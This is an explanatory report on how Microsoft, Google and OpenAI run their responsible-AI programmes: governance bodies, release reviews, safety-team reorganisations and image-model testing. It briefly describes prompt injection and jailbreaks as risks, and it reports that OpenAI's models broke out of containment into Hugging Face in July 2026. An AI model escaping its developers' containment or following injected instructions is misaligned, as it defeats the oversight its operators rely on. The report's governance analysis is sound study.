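# Corporate responsible-AI programmes at large developers: how they work and why they remain immature

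## What a responsible-AI programme does and what "immature" means

A responsible-AI programme is the set of people, rules, reviews and tools that a company uses to find and reduce harms from the AI it builds or sells. Examples of these harms include a hiring tool ranking women lower, a chatbot giving out a customer's address, and a model helping someone build a weapon. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each run such a programme.

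The programmes grew out of short statements of principle. Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, according to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Microsoft commissioned a human rights assessment of AI the same year and in 2019 wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its product teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The principles are very general. Microsoft's are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Principles this general can't be used directly to test a product, so most of the work is turning them into tasks that an engineer can finish and a reviewer can check.

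### One feature, from idea to complaint

A hypothetical company wants its chatbot to read a photograph of a blood-test result and explain the numbers. In May 2026 Microsoft released a similar product, Copilot Health, which lets users bring health records, data from wearable devices and medical questions to the Copilot assistant.

The product team starts by checking which rules apply. Microsoft sets core requirements for every AI model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular scenarios, such as software agents or emotionally sensitive conversation. It also bars some categories of use.

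The next step is risk mapping, in which the team writes down who will use the feature and what could go wrong. The model may misread a digit, a fourteen-year-old may upload a result, or someone may hide instructions to the chatbot inside the photograph (prompt injection). For Copilot Health, Microsoft's team singled out answers with no credible medical source and questions that lack context. Its example is a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight.

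Mapping also determines how much scrutiny the feature gets. Microsoft reserves the label "Sensitive Use" for systems that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A central team reviews Sensitive Uses. Copilot Health went through this review, and the blood-test reader would surely need it too.

The team then tests the model. Software can run thousands of sample photographs through it and score the answers, but other tests need people. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, judged Copilot Health's answers for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Red teams, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, looked for unusual cases.

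The team adds safeguards against the problems it finds in testing, then tests again. Copilot Health, for example, asks follow-up questions and shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Safeguards usually have drawbacks. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the prompts didn't mention them. The team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

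The internal release review then determines whether the feature may launch and on what conditions. Those conditions can matter as much as the decision to launch. For example, Microsoft first opened Copilot Health only to selected US users aged 18 and over, the group that had taken part in its user research.

Six weeks after the imagined launch, a user complains that the chatbot misread one digit in her photograph and called a high potassium result normal. Her complaint arrives as a support ticket. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists other ways a company can learn of a problem, such as automated monitoring, reports from employees, and notices from regulators or the press. Somebody has to work out how serious the error is, whether other users got wrong readings, and whether to switch the feature off in the meantime. The team had foreseen misread digits, so it also has to find out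 why the tests missed this one. Perhaps every test photograph was taken straight on and hers was at an angle. If the programme works, the team adds angled photographs to the test set and the next version has to pass them, whereas in a failing programme a support agent just apologises and closes the ticket.

### The four NIST functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that divides responsible-AI work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies often use these terms.

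*Govern* applies to the whole organisation. It covers policies, training, an inventory of the company's AI systems, and executives' responsibility for decisions about risk. In the blood-test story, this function provided the rulebook and gave the reviewers their authority. NIST explains that the other three functions can apply to one system at a time.

*Map* establishes the system's context: its intended uses, likely users, parts from other companies and possible harms. The company should then know enough to make a first go/no-go decision, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). *Measure* means testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part, and it wants a written record of any risk the company cannot measure. *Manage* covers the company's response to the results. The company can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious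 risk, and it needs a way to shut down a system that behaves badly. The potassium complaint involves two functions, because NIST puts channels for user reports and appeals under measure, and incident response under manage.

NIST describes the functions as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence and lets organisations pick the parts that suit them, so "aligned with NIST" is a weak claim. Microsoft organises its programme around the four functions and adds a central review before release. Google arranged its 2025 report under the same four headings. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" the framework and by ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Any of these statements could be true of a company that does a great deal or one that does rather little. NIST is also revising the framework, so the benchmark will change.

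### Two branches

The blood-test reader belongs to a branch that can be called product responsibility, which deals with bias, privacy, harmful content and bad advice. Teams in this branch usually start from how a product will be used, and ask who will rely on it and whom it might hurt.

The other branch, frontier safety, starts from what the most capable models could do in anyone's hands or on their own. It covers chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The scale of harm also differs. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

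Companies divide the work along this split. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts catastrophic risks, and separate platform safety teams that monitor use and write and enforce usage policies. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* likewise separates capability levels for severe risks from the modelling of other harms, including harmful content. In Google's *Progress Report* (2026), content safety policies cover topics such as child safety and medical information, while a separate Frontier Safety Framework covers "more nascent risks". Microsoft first published frontier rules in February 2025, about six years after the first version of its Standard. It has since rewritten the Standard so that teams that follow it should reach the same frontier requirements.

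The product and frontier branches overlap. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a frontier risk, yet it believes that monitoring after release may handle much of that risk better than testing models before release. Monitoring how people use a product is routine work for the product branch. Microsoft covered both harmful content and cyber misuse in the same exercise when it mapped the risks of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. Still, the branches differ in age, staff and methods. A company can be good at one and poor at the other, so calling a whole programme "immature" is not very informative unless one says which part is meant.

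### Four questions and a scale

Maturity is about how firmly a practice is in place, and four questions get at most of it:

- Is the practice written down?
- Does it cover everything it should?
- Does anyone measure its effect?
- Can it stop or change a launch?

Suppose the imagined company has a written rule that clinicians must test every health feature. This satisfies the first question, and the programme looks fine on paper. But coverage fails because the search team has built a symptom checker that nobody thought of as a health feature. The company also counts how many clinicians took part but never checks whether their testing reduces wrong answers, and the reviewers can comment on a launch but not delay it.

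Companies tend to report their programmes' activity, which is easier to measure than its effects. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of its business-conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. That is good evidence of coverage, but not of whether anyone builds safer products afterwards. Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The process is busy, but the count doesn't show how many launches changed because of the reviews.

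Managers have long graded software development and other business processes on staged scales, and researchers have applied the idea to AI. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) uses five stages. The table paraphrases its definitions for practical safeguards and adds an invented example of checking whether the blood-test reader works in Spanish.

| Stage | Meaning, after Reuel and colleagues | Example |
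| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | The company does nothing about risks it has identified | Staff know the feature answers in Spanish, and nobody tests it |
| Assessing | Some awareness, with few or no formal measures | A manager asks a Spanish-speaking colleague to try a few questions |
| Determined | A few measures fully in operation, most ad hoc or just starting | A written Spanish test set exists, and two of nine health teams run it |
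| Managed | A wide range of measures in operation across all relevant systems | Every health feature must pass tests in each launch language |
| Optimized | State-of-the-art measures, with continuous monitoring and adjustment | Complaints from Spanish speakers become new tests, and a drop in scores holds the next release |

TSPA, the professional association for people who work on user safety, has a coarser scale that runs from "informal" through "repeatable" to "mature". At the informal stage, safety work depends largely on opportunity and on relationships between product teams and safety staff. Whether anyone checks the blood-test reader would then depend largely on whether its product team knows someone on the safety staff.

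Reuel and colleagues score plans and practice separately. This is the most useful feature of their model, because a company can have an ethics board and extensive policies while releasing products without safeguards. None of the 1,000 companies they surveyed reached the top stage on both. But a safeguard earns 100 points if the executive answering the survey says it is fully in operation, and zero otherwise, so a filter that catches nothing can score as well as one that catches everything. The scale covers the first two of the four questions reasonably well, but is much weaker on whether a practice works or can delay a launch.

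### What counts as manual

Work is manual when a person must make, enter or check each item, so twice as many items take roughly twice as many hours.

Before releasing its second image generator, MAI-Image-2, Microsoft had people manually review more than 2,000 generated pictures. It also has automated tools called "image judges", which scan pictures for disallowed content after the generator has made them. Many processes combine manual and automated steps. For example, Microsoft employees preparing a launch answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software then routes them to the relevant requirements.

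Statistics often blur the line between automated and manual moderation. The European Commission keeps a database of content-moderation decisions by online platforms, with about 3.8 billion entries over a recent six-month period. The Commission classes 43% of them as fully automated. The other 57% cannot be called strictly manual, because a program might find a thousand copies of one video and a person might confirm the match once.

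Manual work is also not always a failing. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. The browsing agent in Google's Chrome needs a person's confirmation before paying or posting on social media. Both strictly fit the definition of manual checks, but they exist to keep a person in charge, and better software wouldn't remove that reason.

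One useful test is whether the company would keep the person if a reliable tool existed. It would probably keep a clinician who decides whether an answer about chest pain is safe, at least in the hard cases, but it would not keep an employee who copies licence terms from a website into a spreadsheet. Only the second kind of work is a sign of immaturity, and even that work can be automated badly. Microsoft's researchers found significant validity problems in tests where one AI system grades another, so a company that saves money by replacing its reviewers with a grader nobody has checked may well become less mature.

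### Developers and users

A company that trains a model chooses the training data, shapes what the model will refuse, and can build in filters. A company that only uses the model chooses who gets access, for what purpose, and who checks the output. For example, a hospital that buys a model to read blood tests can't inspect the training data, but it can forbid its nurses to set a dose based on the model's output. Other companies fall between these two groups because they modify someone else's model.

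Microsoft both develops and deploys AI, and its rewritten Standard now has a chapter for each role. The Developer Chapter covers Microsoft's own AI. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft provides to its employees or the public. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team starts from the original developer's documentation, assesses the risks of its own intended use, records the remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead, and monitors the result.

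Under Microsoft's guidance, customers who use its finished AI services remain responsible for training their staff, setting usage policies, checking outputs and working out which laws apply. But in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 88% of companies placed responsibility for reducing generative AI's risks on the developers of the underlying models rather than on end users. Harm gets through easily when the two sides disagree like this, because the hospital assumes that the developer tested angled photographs while the developer assumes that a nurse will look at the original result.

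The distinction also limits what surveys can prove. The companies in that sample include some that develop AI, some that modify it and some that only use it, and all of them reported on themselves in early 2024. Their average is weak evidence about the few firms that train the largest models.

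## Who has authority over AI risk at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

A release review can hold back a product only if someone involved can refuse approval. Companies use the word "oversight" loosely, for anything from a veto over a launch to a presentation to directors a few times a year. The table lists the main bodies at the three companies.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does | Can it stop a launch? |
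| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: champions | Staff inside product groups | Help teams apply the Responsible AI Standard | No formal power |
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Central specialists | Reviews Sensitive Uses and advises on new capabilities | Probably, but the power is not explicit |
| Microsoft: Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice presidents, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott | Oversees the programme every quarter | Its members can, as executives |
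| Microsoft: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Members of the board | Follows progress and discusses risk | Not its usual role |
| Google: Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind; members not named | Approves model releases | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Google: application forums and expert reviews | Reviewers for particular products and risks | Review products built on the models | Presumably |
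| Google: AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises on long-term risks and opportunities | No |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Recommends safeguards | No |
| OpenAI: leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Accepts or rejects the recommendations | Yes |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Oversees safety decisions | Yes |

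### Microsoft

Microsoft's chain starts in the product groups, where the champions help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. Division-level leaders work with the champions, put policy changes into practice and support the corporate vice presidents on the Responsible AI Council, who come from engineering, sales and the business functions. Smith, Microsoft's president, and Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council's quarterly meetings, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

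The Council can't be deciding ordinary launches. Microsoft does so many reviews a year that the Council would have to get through more than 600 at each of its four meetings. It is more useful for giving the programme authority inside the company, because a vice president who runs a product can order a team to wait, unlike a champion several levels down.

Most case-by-case authority therefore seems to lie with the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Uses programme. Microsoft describes this work as "oversight" and "guidance", which leaves unclear what happens when a product team facing a launch deadline disagrees with the office.

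In 2019 Smith said that human rights concerns had led Microsoft to turn down a California police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. This is some evidence that Microsoft does refuse business, but it was one sale to one customer. Holding back a major Copilot release would cost far more and would be a much better test of the reviewers' power.

The office added an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025. It looks at capabilities such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer before formal policy fully covers them. Such early advice is sensible, although a team in a hurry can presumably decline advice more easily than a requirement.

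Microsoft's responsible-AI leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft says the briefings are meant to update directors on progress and bring AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk. They inform directors but are not a launch approval, though the board can always instruct management to stop something.

### Google

At Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models, a Launch Review forum approves model releases. Products built on those models go through separate launch forums and central reviews by risk experts, according to Google's February 2026 report.

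Google's statement that its forum "approves" releases is clearer than Microsoft's "guidance", because a body that approves releases can also refuse to approve one. However, the forum sits inside the division whose models it judges. Google describes what the forum does but not who its members are, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers who built a model outnumber the people whose job is to question it. Outsiders also can't tell how often the forum has refused approval.

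Splitting model review from product review makes practical sense because a reviewer of a Gemini model can't foresee every product that will use it, and a reviewer of a browser agent can't retest the whole model. But some risks come from the combination of model and product. If a model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a web page, that is a modest problem in a chatbot but a serious one in an agent that can spend the user's money. The product forum has to know about the weakness and take responsibility for it, even though another forum has already approved the model.

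Google's most senior body dealing with AI risk is the AGI Futures Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The Council's members are senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations about long-term opportunities and risks, on topics from safety and security to "scientific moonshots". Despite its seniority, it has no part in approving releases.

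### OpenAI's chain of authority

OpenAI has published more than the other two about who decides, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from across the company, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership then makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership may reject the group's advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

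The advisory group's position is also weaker in law than in OpenAI's own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new legal requirements. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, said this document does not give the advisory group the job of judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but if the critics are right, OpenAI could probably bypass the group without a penalty. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

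The committee that oversees OpenAI's leadership has changed a great deal since it began. In May 2024 its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the heads of several technical teams. Altman was therefore helping to supervise decisions he was responsible for. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

Four months later OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

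### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its investors but also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

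The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions. The most important one for AI risk is that when directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not investors' financial interests. A director weighing a risky launch should consider the possible harm to the public and ignore the revenue OpenAI would lose by delaying.

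OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain describes this as an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns went beyond existential threats to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI, including chatbots that damage people's mental health. On his broad reading, almost every major launch raises a safety issue, so directors should be setting revenue aside most of the time. A narrow reading would limit the rule to a few extreme cases. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the contract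 terms and the board resolution that define the committee's powers.

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, suggests that the committee has used its authority. He said that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

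This is better evidence than a count of meetings because it concerns launches that were delayed. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. And since the company never pushed back, nobody has seen what happens when the committee wants a delay and management badly wants to launch.

### One board or two

The Foundation's control is only as independent as its directors. When the critics wrote in September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee's 2024 members were all still serving, everyone on it except the chair sat on both boards. The Foundation's directors have the power to remove the company's directors, but that power looks rather theoretical because they would mostly be removing themselves.

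Shared directors have the advantage of seeing the company's plans early, while a fully separate board would rely on what management chose to tell it. OpenAI also agreed to give these directors annual training on their duties to each organisation, but training can't remove the conflict of interest. In 2026 OpenAI added two more shared directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

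The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. The critics complained that ten months had passed without one. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, which appears to meet the requirement. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. As an observer, he can follow the company's discussions without sharing responsibility for its commercial decisions.

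Christiano also brings technical knowledge that a committee of business and security leaders might lack. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has since worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He still holds that post but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

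In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

Adding one expert doesn't answer the critics' doubts about staffing. The committee's members all work part-time. The company must give the Foundation the resources and people it reasonably needs, yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. There may be oversight staff whom OpenAI hasn't announced. If not, the committee depends heavily on briefings from the people it oversees and would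 struggle to notice what they leave out. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

OpenAI's published rules were out of date too. The critics found that, as of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework was still the April 2025 version. It did not mention that OpenAI now consists of two organisations, or that the committee can require safeguards and stop a deployment, so it gave employees an incomplete account of who can halt a launch.

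Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gain the power to elect a majority of its board. They influence safety by choosing directors rather than reviewing individual releases. This makes the Trust more separate from the business than OpenAI's overlapping boards, but it is slower to act and has no equivalent of the committee's power to halt a launch. Large enough majorities of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

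### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Boards learn about AI risk mostly from the staff who measure it, and OpenAI reorganised those staff in July 2026. It put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

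In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

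The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work, with senior specialists dividing it by subject in both. They differ on whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because, under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, the team pulled together research, test results and forecasts from across the company and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

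Someone still needs to assess a model's risks together, because dangers can combine. For example, a model might be fairly good at both planning biology experiments and breaking into computer systems. The biology lead and the cyber lead might each find it acceptable, but the two skills together could help someone design an experiment and then get restricted materials by tampering with a supplier's orders.

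OpenAI had seemed to want one person in charge of all this. In December 2025 it was recruiting a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy behind the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The spokesperson's August statement didn't mention that post. Jain may now combine the findings, in which case the reorganisation may have changed little. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by naming who writes the combined assessment.

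### Earlier closures

OpenAI's history makes the denial harder to take on trust. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, after both team leaders left. Later that year it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. OpenAI also created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company broke up that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

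Microsoft and Google have both broken up teams that worked on responsible AI. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, who had worked with product designers to apply the company's principles, but it kept its Office of Responsible AI. In early 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the AI Principles, and moved much of it into trust and safety, the part of the company that deals with abuse and harmful content. Google had also cancelled an external ethics council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, following protests over the choice of members.

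A company may close a team and still care about its work. Google's reviewers largely kept reviewing, and a bigger department may have given them more influence. Companies also regularly create and merge teams in other fields. Still, each reorganisation breaks working relationships and raises the question of who inherited the team's authority. Colleagues' habit of stopping when a particular person objects is much harder to transfer to a new manager than a list of tasks.

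### Safety staff inside or outside the product team

The argument for embedding safety staff is that they can change a product while changes are still easy to make. With the blood-test reader from the previous section, a specialist who sits with the engineers might ask about angled photographs in the second week and get them into the tests by the third. A central reviewer might raise the same point two days before launch, when the only choices are to delay or to launch without those tests. Central reviewers also tend to know less about the product, and a team that sees them as police will tell them less.

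Embedding safety staff in research teams matters even more for the largest models. Much of the safety work on these models involves changing how they learn, which researchers can't do without taking part in the training runs. A separate safety department could easily end up writing policies about models it barely understands. This is a good argument for OpenAI's merger of research and safety.

The main argument for separating risk specialists from product teams is that an embedded specialist who wants to delay a launch has to ask the manager responsible for it, who may also decide the specialist's pay and promotion. Some specialists will object anyway, but a company shouldn't rely on its employees being unusually brave. A separate team can also compare products, notice flaws that several of them share, and apply the same standard to teams with powerful bosses.

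Both arguments seem largely right, because they apply to different jobs. People close to the product are better placed to find problems and build safeguards, but someone who doesn't gain from the launch should decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Microsoft's structure roughly follows this division, with champions in the product groups and a central office for the hardest cases. Google reviews product risks centrally, but decisions about its models stay inside Google DeepMind.

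OpenAI has brought the people who build its systems closer together and left independent judgement mostly to the Safety and Security Committee. The company's advisory group is made up of its own leaders and can't overrule the chief executive, so the few part-time directors on the committee carry a lot of responsibility.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide these roles using a model called the three lines of defence. The people who run an activity are the first line and own its risks. A risk or compliance function is the second line, which sets standards and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which checks whether the other two did what they were supposed to do. Auditors don't approve products, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they audit.

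For the blood-test reader, the product team would test the feature and the central reviewers would set conditions for its launch. A year later, an internal auditor might pick 20 health features at random and check that each went through review and that its team met the conditions and kept to them after launch. Comparing the list of reviewed features with everything the company had launched could also reveal the overlooked symptom checker.

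Product and research teams do most of the testing at all three companies, so the first line of defence is easy to identify. Microsoft has the clearest second line, the Office of Responsible AI. Google's central expert reviews serve as a second line for its products. Google's Launch Review forum is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind both builds the models and approves them.

At OpenAI the second line consists of the safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group. Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to an executive who is also responsible for research, so the first and second lines share a manager one level above the head of safety. Banks normally keep their chief risk officer out of the chain of command of the people who take the risks.

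Internal audit is the least visible line at all three companies. Microsoft and Alphabet have internal auditors who may well examine AI reviews, but neither company mentions them when describing who governs AI. OpenAI promised in its restructuring to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, which could in principle commission such work. Its Safety and Security Committee can't audit release decisions independently because it takes part in them, and it has no known staff to carry out audits.

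OpenAI has relied on outsiders instead. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report. In September 2026 Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluators can be more independent than any internal auditor, but they see only what the company agrees to show them, while an internal auditor usually has a standing right to request documents.

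### The October firings

Soon after that promise, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

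The three disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the account for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Without those details, outsiders can't judge who is right.

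Whoever is right, the case matters for directors' authority over AI risk because they learn about problems from staff. OpenAI's 2024 plan for the Safety and Security Committee relied on regular contact with safety staff. If those employees become afraid to raise concerns, the committee can still stop a launch but will hear about fewer of the problems that would justify doing so. Microsoft recently addressed the same weakness, at least formally, by updating its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

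Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council because they regarded these bodies as responsible for safety oversight. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. They asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company that plans to give outside evaluators the same access as employees will need such rules anyway.

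## How products and models are tested and reviewed before release

Reviewers who can stop a launch get most of their evidence from the team that wants to launch: a description of the product, a list of its risks and a set of test results. Of the three companies, Microsoft describes most fully how its teams prepare this evidence.

### Microsoft's rulebook

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped Microsoft rewrite its Responsible AI Standard over the past year. The standard's Developer Chapter now divides the company's own AI into three layers, from bottom to top: models, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2; platform services, which customers use to build their own AI systems; and applications, such as Copilot.

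The first core requirement at every layer is to "know" the technology, which means working out what it can do, where people will use it and whether either triggers extra scenario requirements. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users and talks with them about their lives has to meet a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires developers to stop it from behaving like a person and to add stronger protections for young users.

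Microsoft can change a scenario requirement without revising the whole Standard. That should help, because in 2024 and 2025 it had to issue separate guidance as its products gained persistent memory and became able to operate a computer. In another example, from Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), systems with the most significant cyber capabilities get some of the company's most rigorous risk management. The weakness of this design is that a scenario requirement has no effect if the team doesn't realise that its product fits the scenario.

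The Deployer Chapter has a similar first step for applications from other companies. A team checks whether its planned use is restricted or sensitive. Restricted uses can't go ahead, and sensitive ones go to review. The team also records the application's purpose and known limits in an internal registry, and the people supervising the application must be able to override or halt it.

### From questionnaire to review

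Microsoft uses its short pre-launch questionnaire to set a product's risk level and requirements. The questions are factual, so people who aren't experts in AI risk can answer them. An engineer can easily say whether a feature keeps information between conversations, but may not know whether that makes it high-risk.

A wrong answer can still put a product through the wrong review process. For example, the team behind the blood-test reader might describe it as a tool for reading photographs and not mention health. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes but doesn't explain how they work.

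Product teams run the basic tests, while central teams focus on the most capable general-purpose models, generative AI and Sensitive Uses. Sensitive Uses include systems that decide who gets healthcare first, safety alarms in factories and cameras that could discourage people from assembling in public.

More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses team's latest cases involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. The team reviewed Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, for this reason. Reviewers worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as well as prompt injection, harmful content and mistakes. Microsoft reports that tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to these problems, but it doesn't say higher than what, or how often attacks succeeded. It then released Cowork to an early-access programme in March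 2026 and to customers generally in June.

### How Microsoft tested MAI-Image-2

Most of MAI-Image-2's safeguards came from MAI-Image-1, so its testing began with the older model. The developers considered explicit violence, nudity and harm to children the main risks. They filtered such material out of the training data so the models would be less likely to learn to produce it.

The team then tested MAI-Image-1 with all its external safeguards switched off. It produced some harmful pictures, especially in response to jailbreaks. This baseline gives the team an idea of what would get through if a filter failed.

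Next the team switched on classifiers that check both the user's prompt and the finished picture. It tried its own hostile prompts, added detectors for the borderline pictures that got through, and repeated the test with a public benchmark. Finally, a separate child-safety review uncovered the trampoline problem.

MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 of its pictures and found very few that might be harmful, and those were ambiguous. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Similar pictures turned up only sporadically in further tests, and the filters blocked all sexualised content involving children. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low.

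Checking two thousand pictures is a lot of work for people, but it is a small sample for a popular product. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful pictures, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 670, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service making a million similar pictures a day would produce about 1,500 harmful ones. Automated tests can cover far more cases, and after launching MAI-Image-1 Microsoft built a platform that generates test scenarios systematically. A central evaluation before the new model's release to outside developers led to stricter filtering of pictures that include children.

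Assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint. Microsoft doesn't say what result would have failed the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers applied a fixed standard or decided after seeing the results that the remaining risk was acceptable. The company has a firmer rule for Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on its websites. If the agent scores below a set threshold on automated tests of accuracy and safety, the team halts deployment.

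### Ten reviews a day

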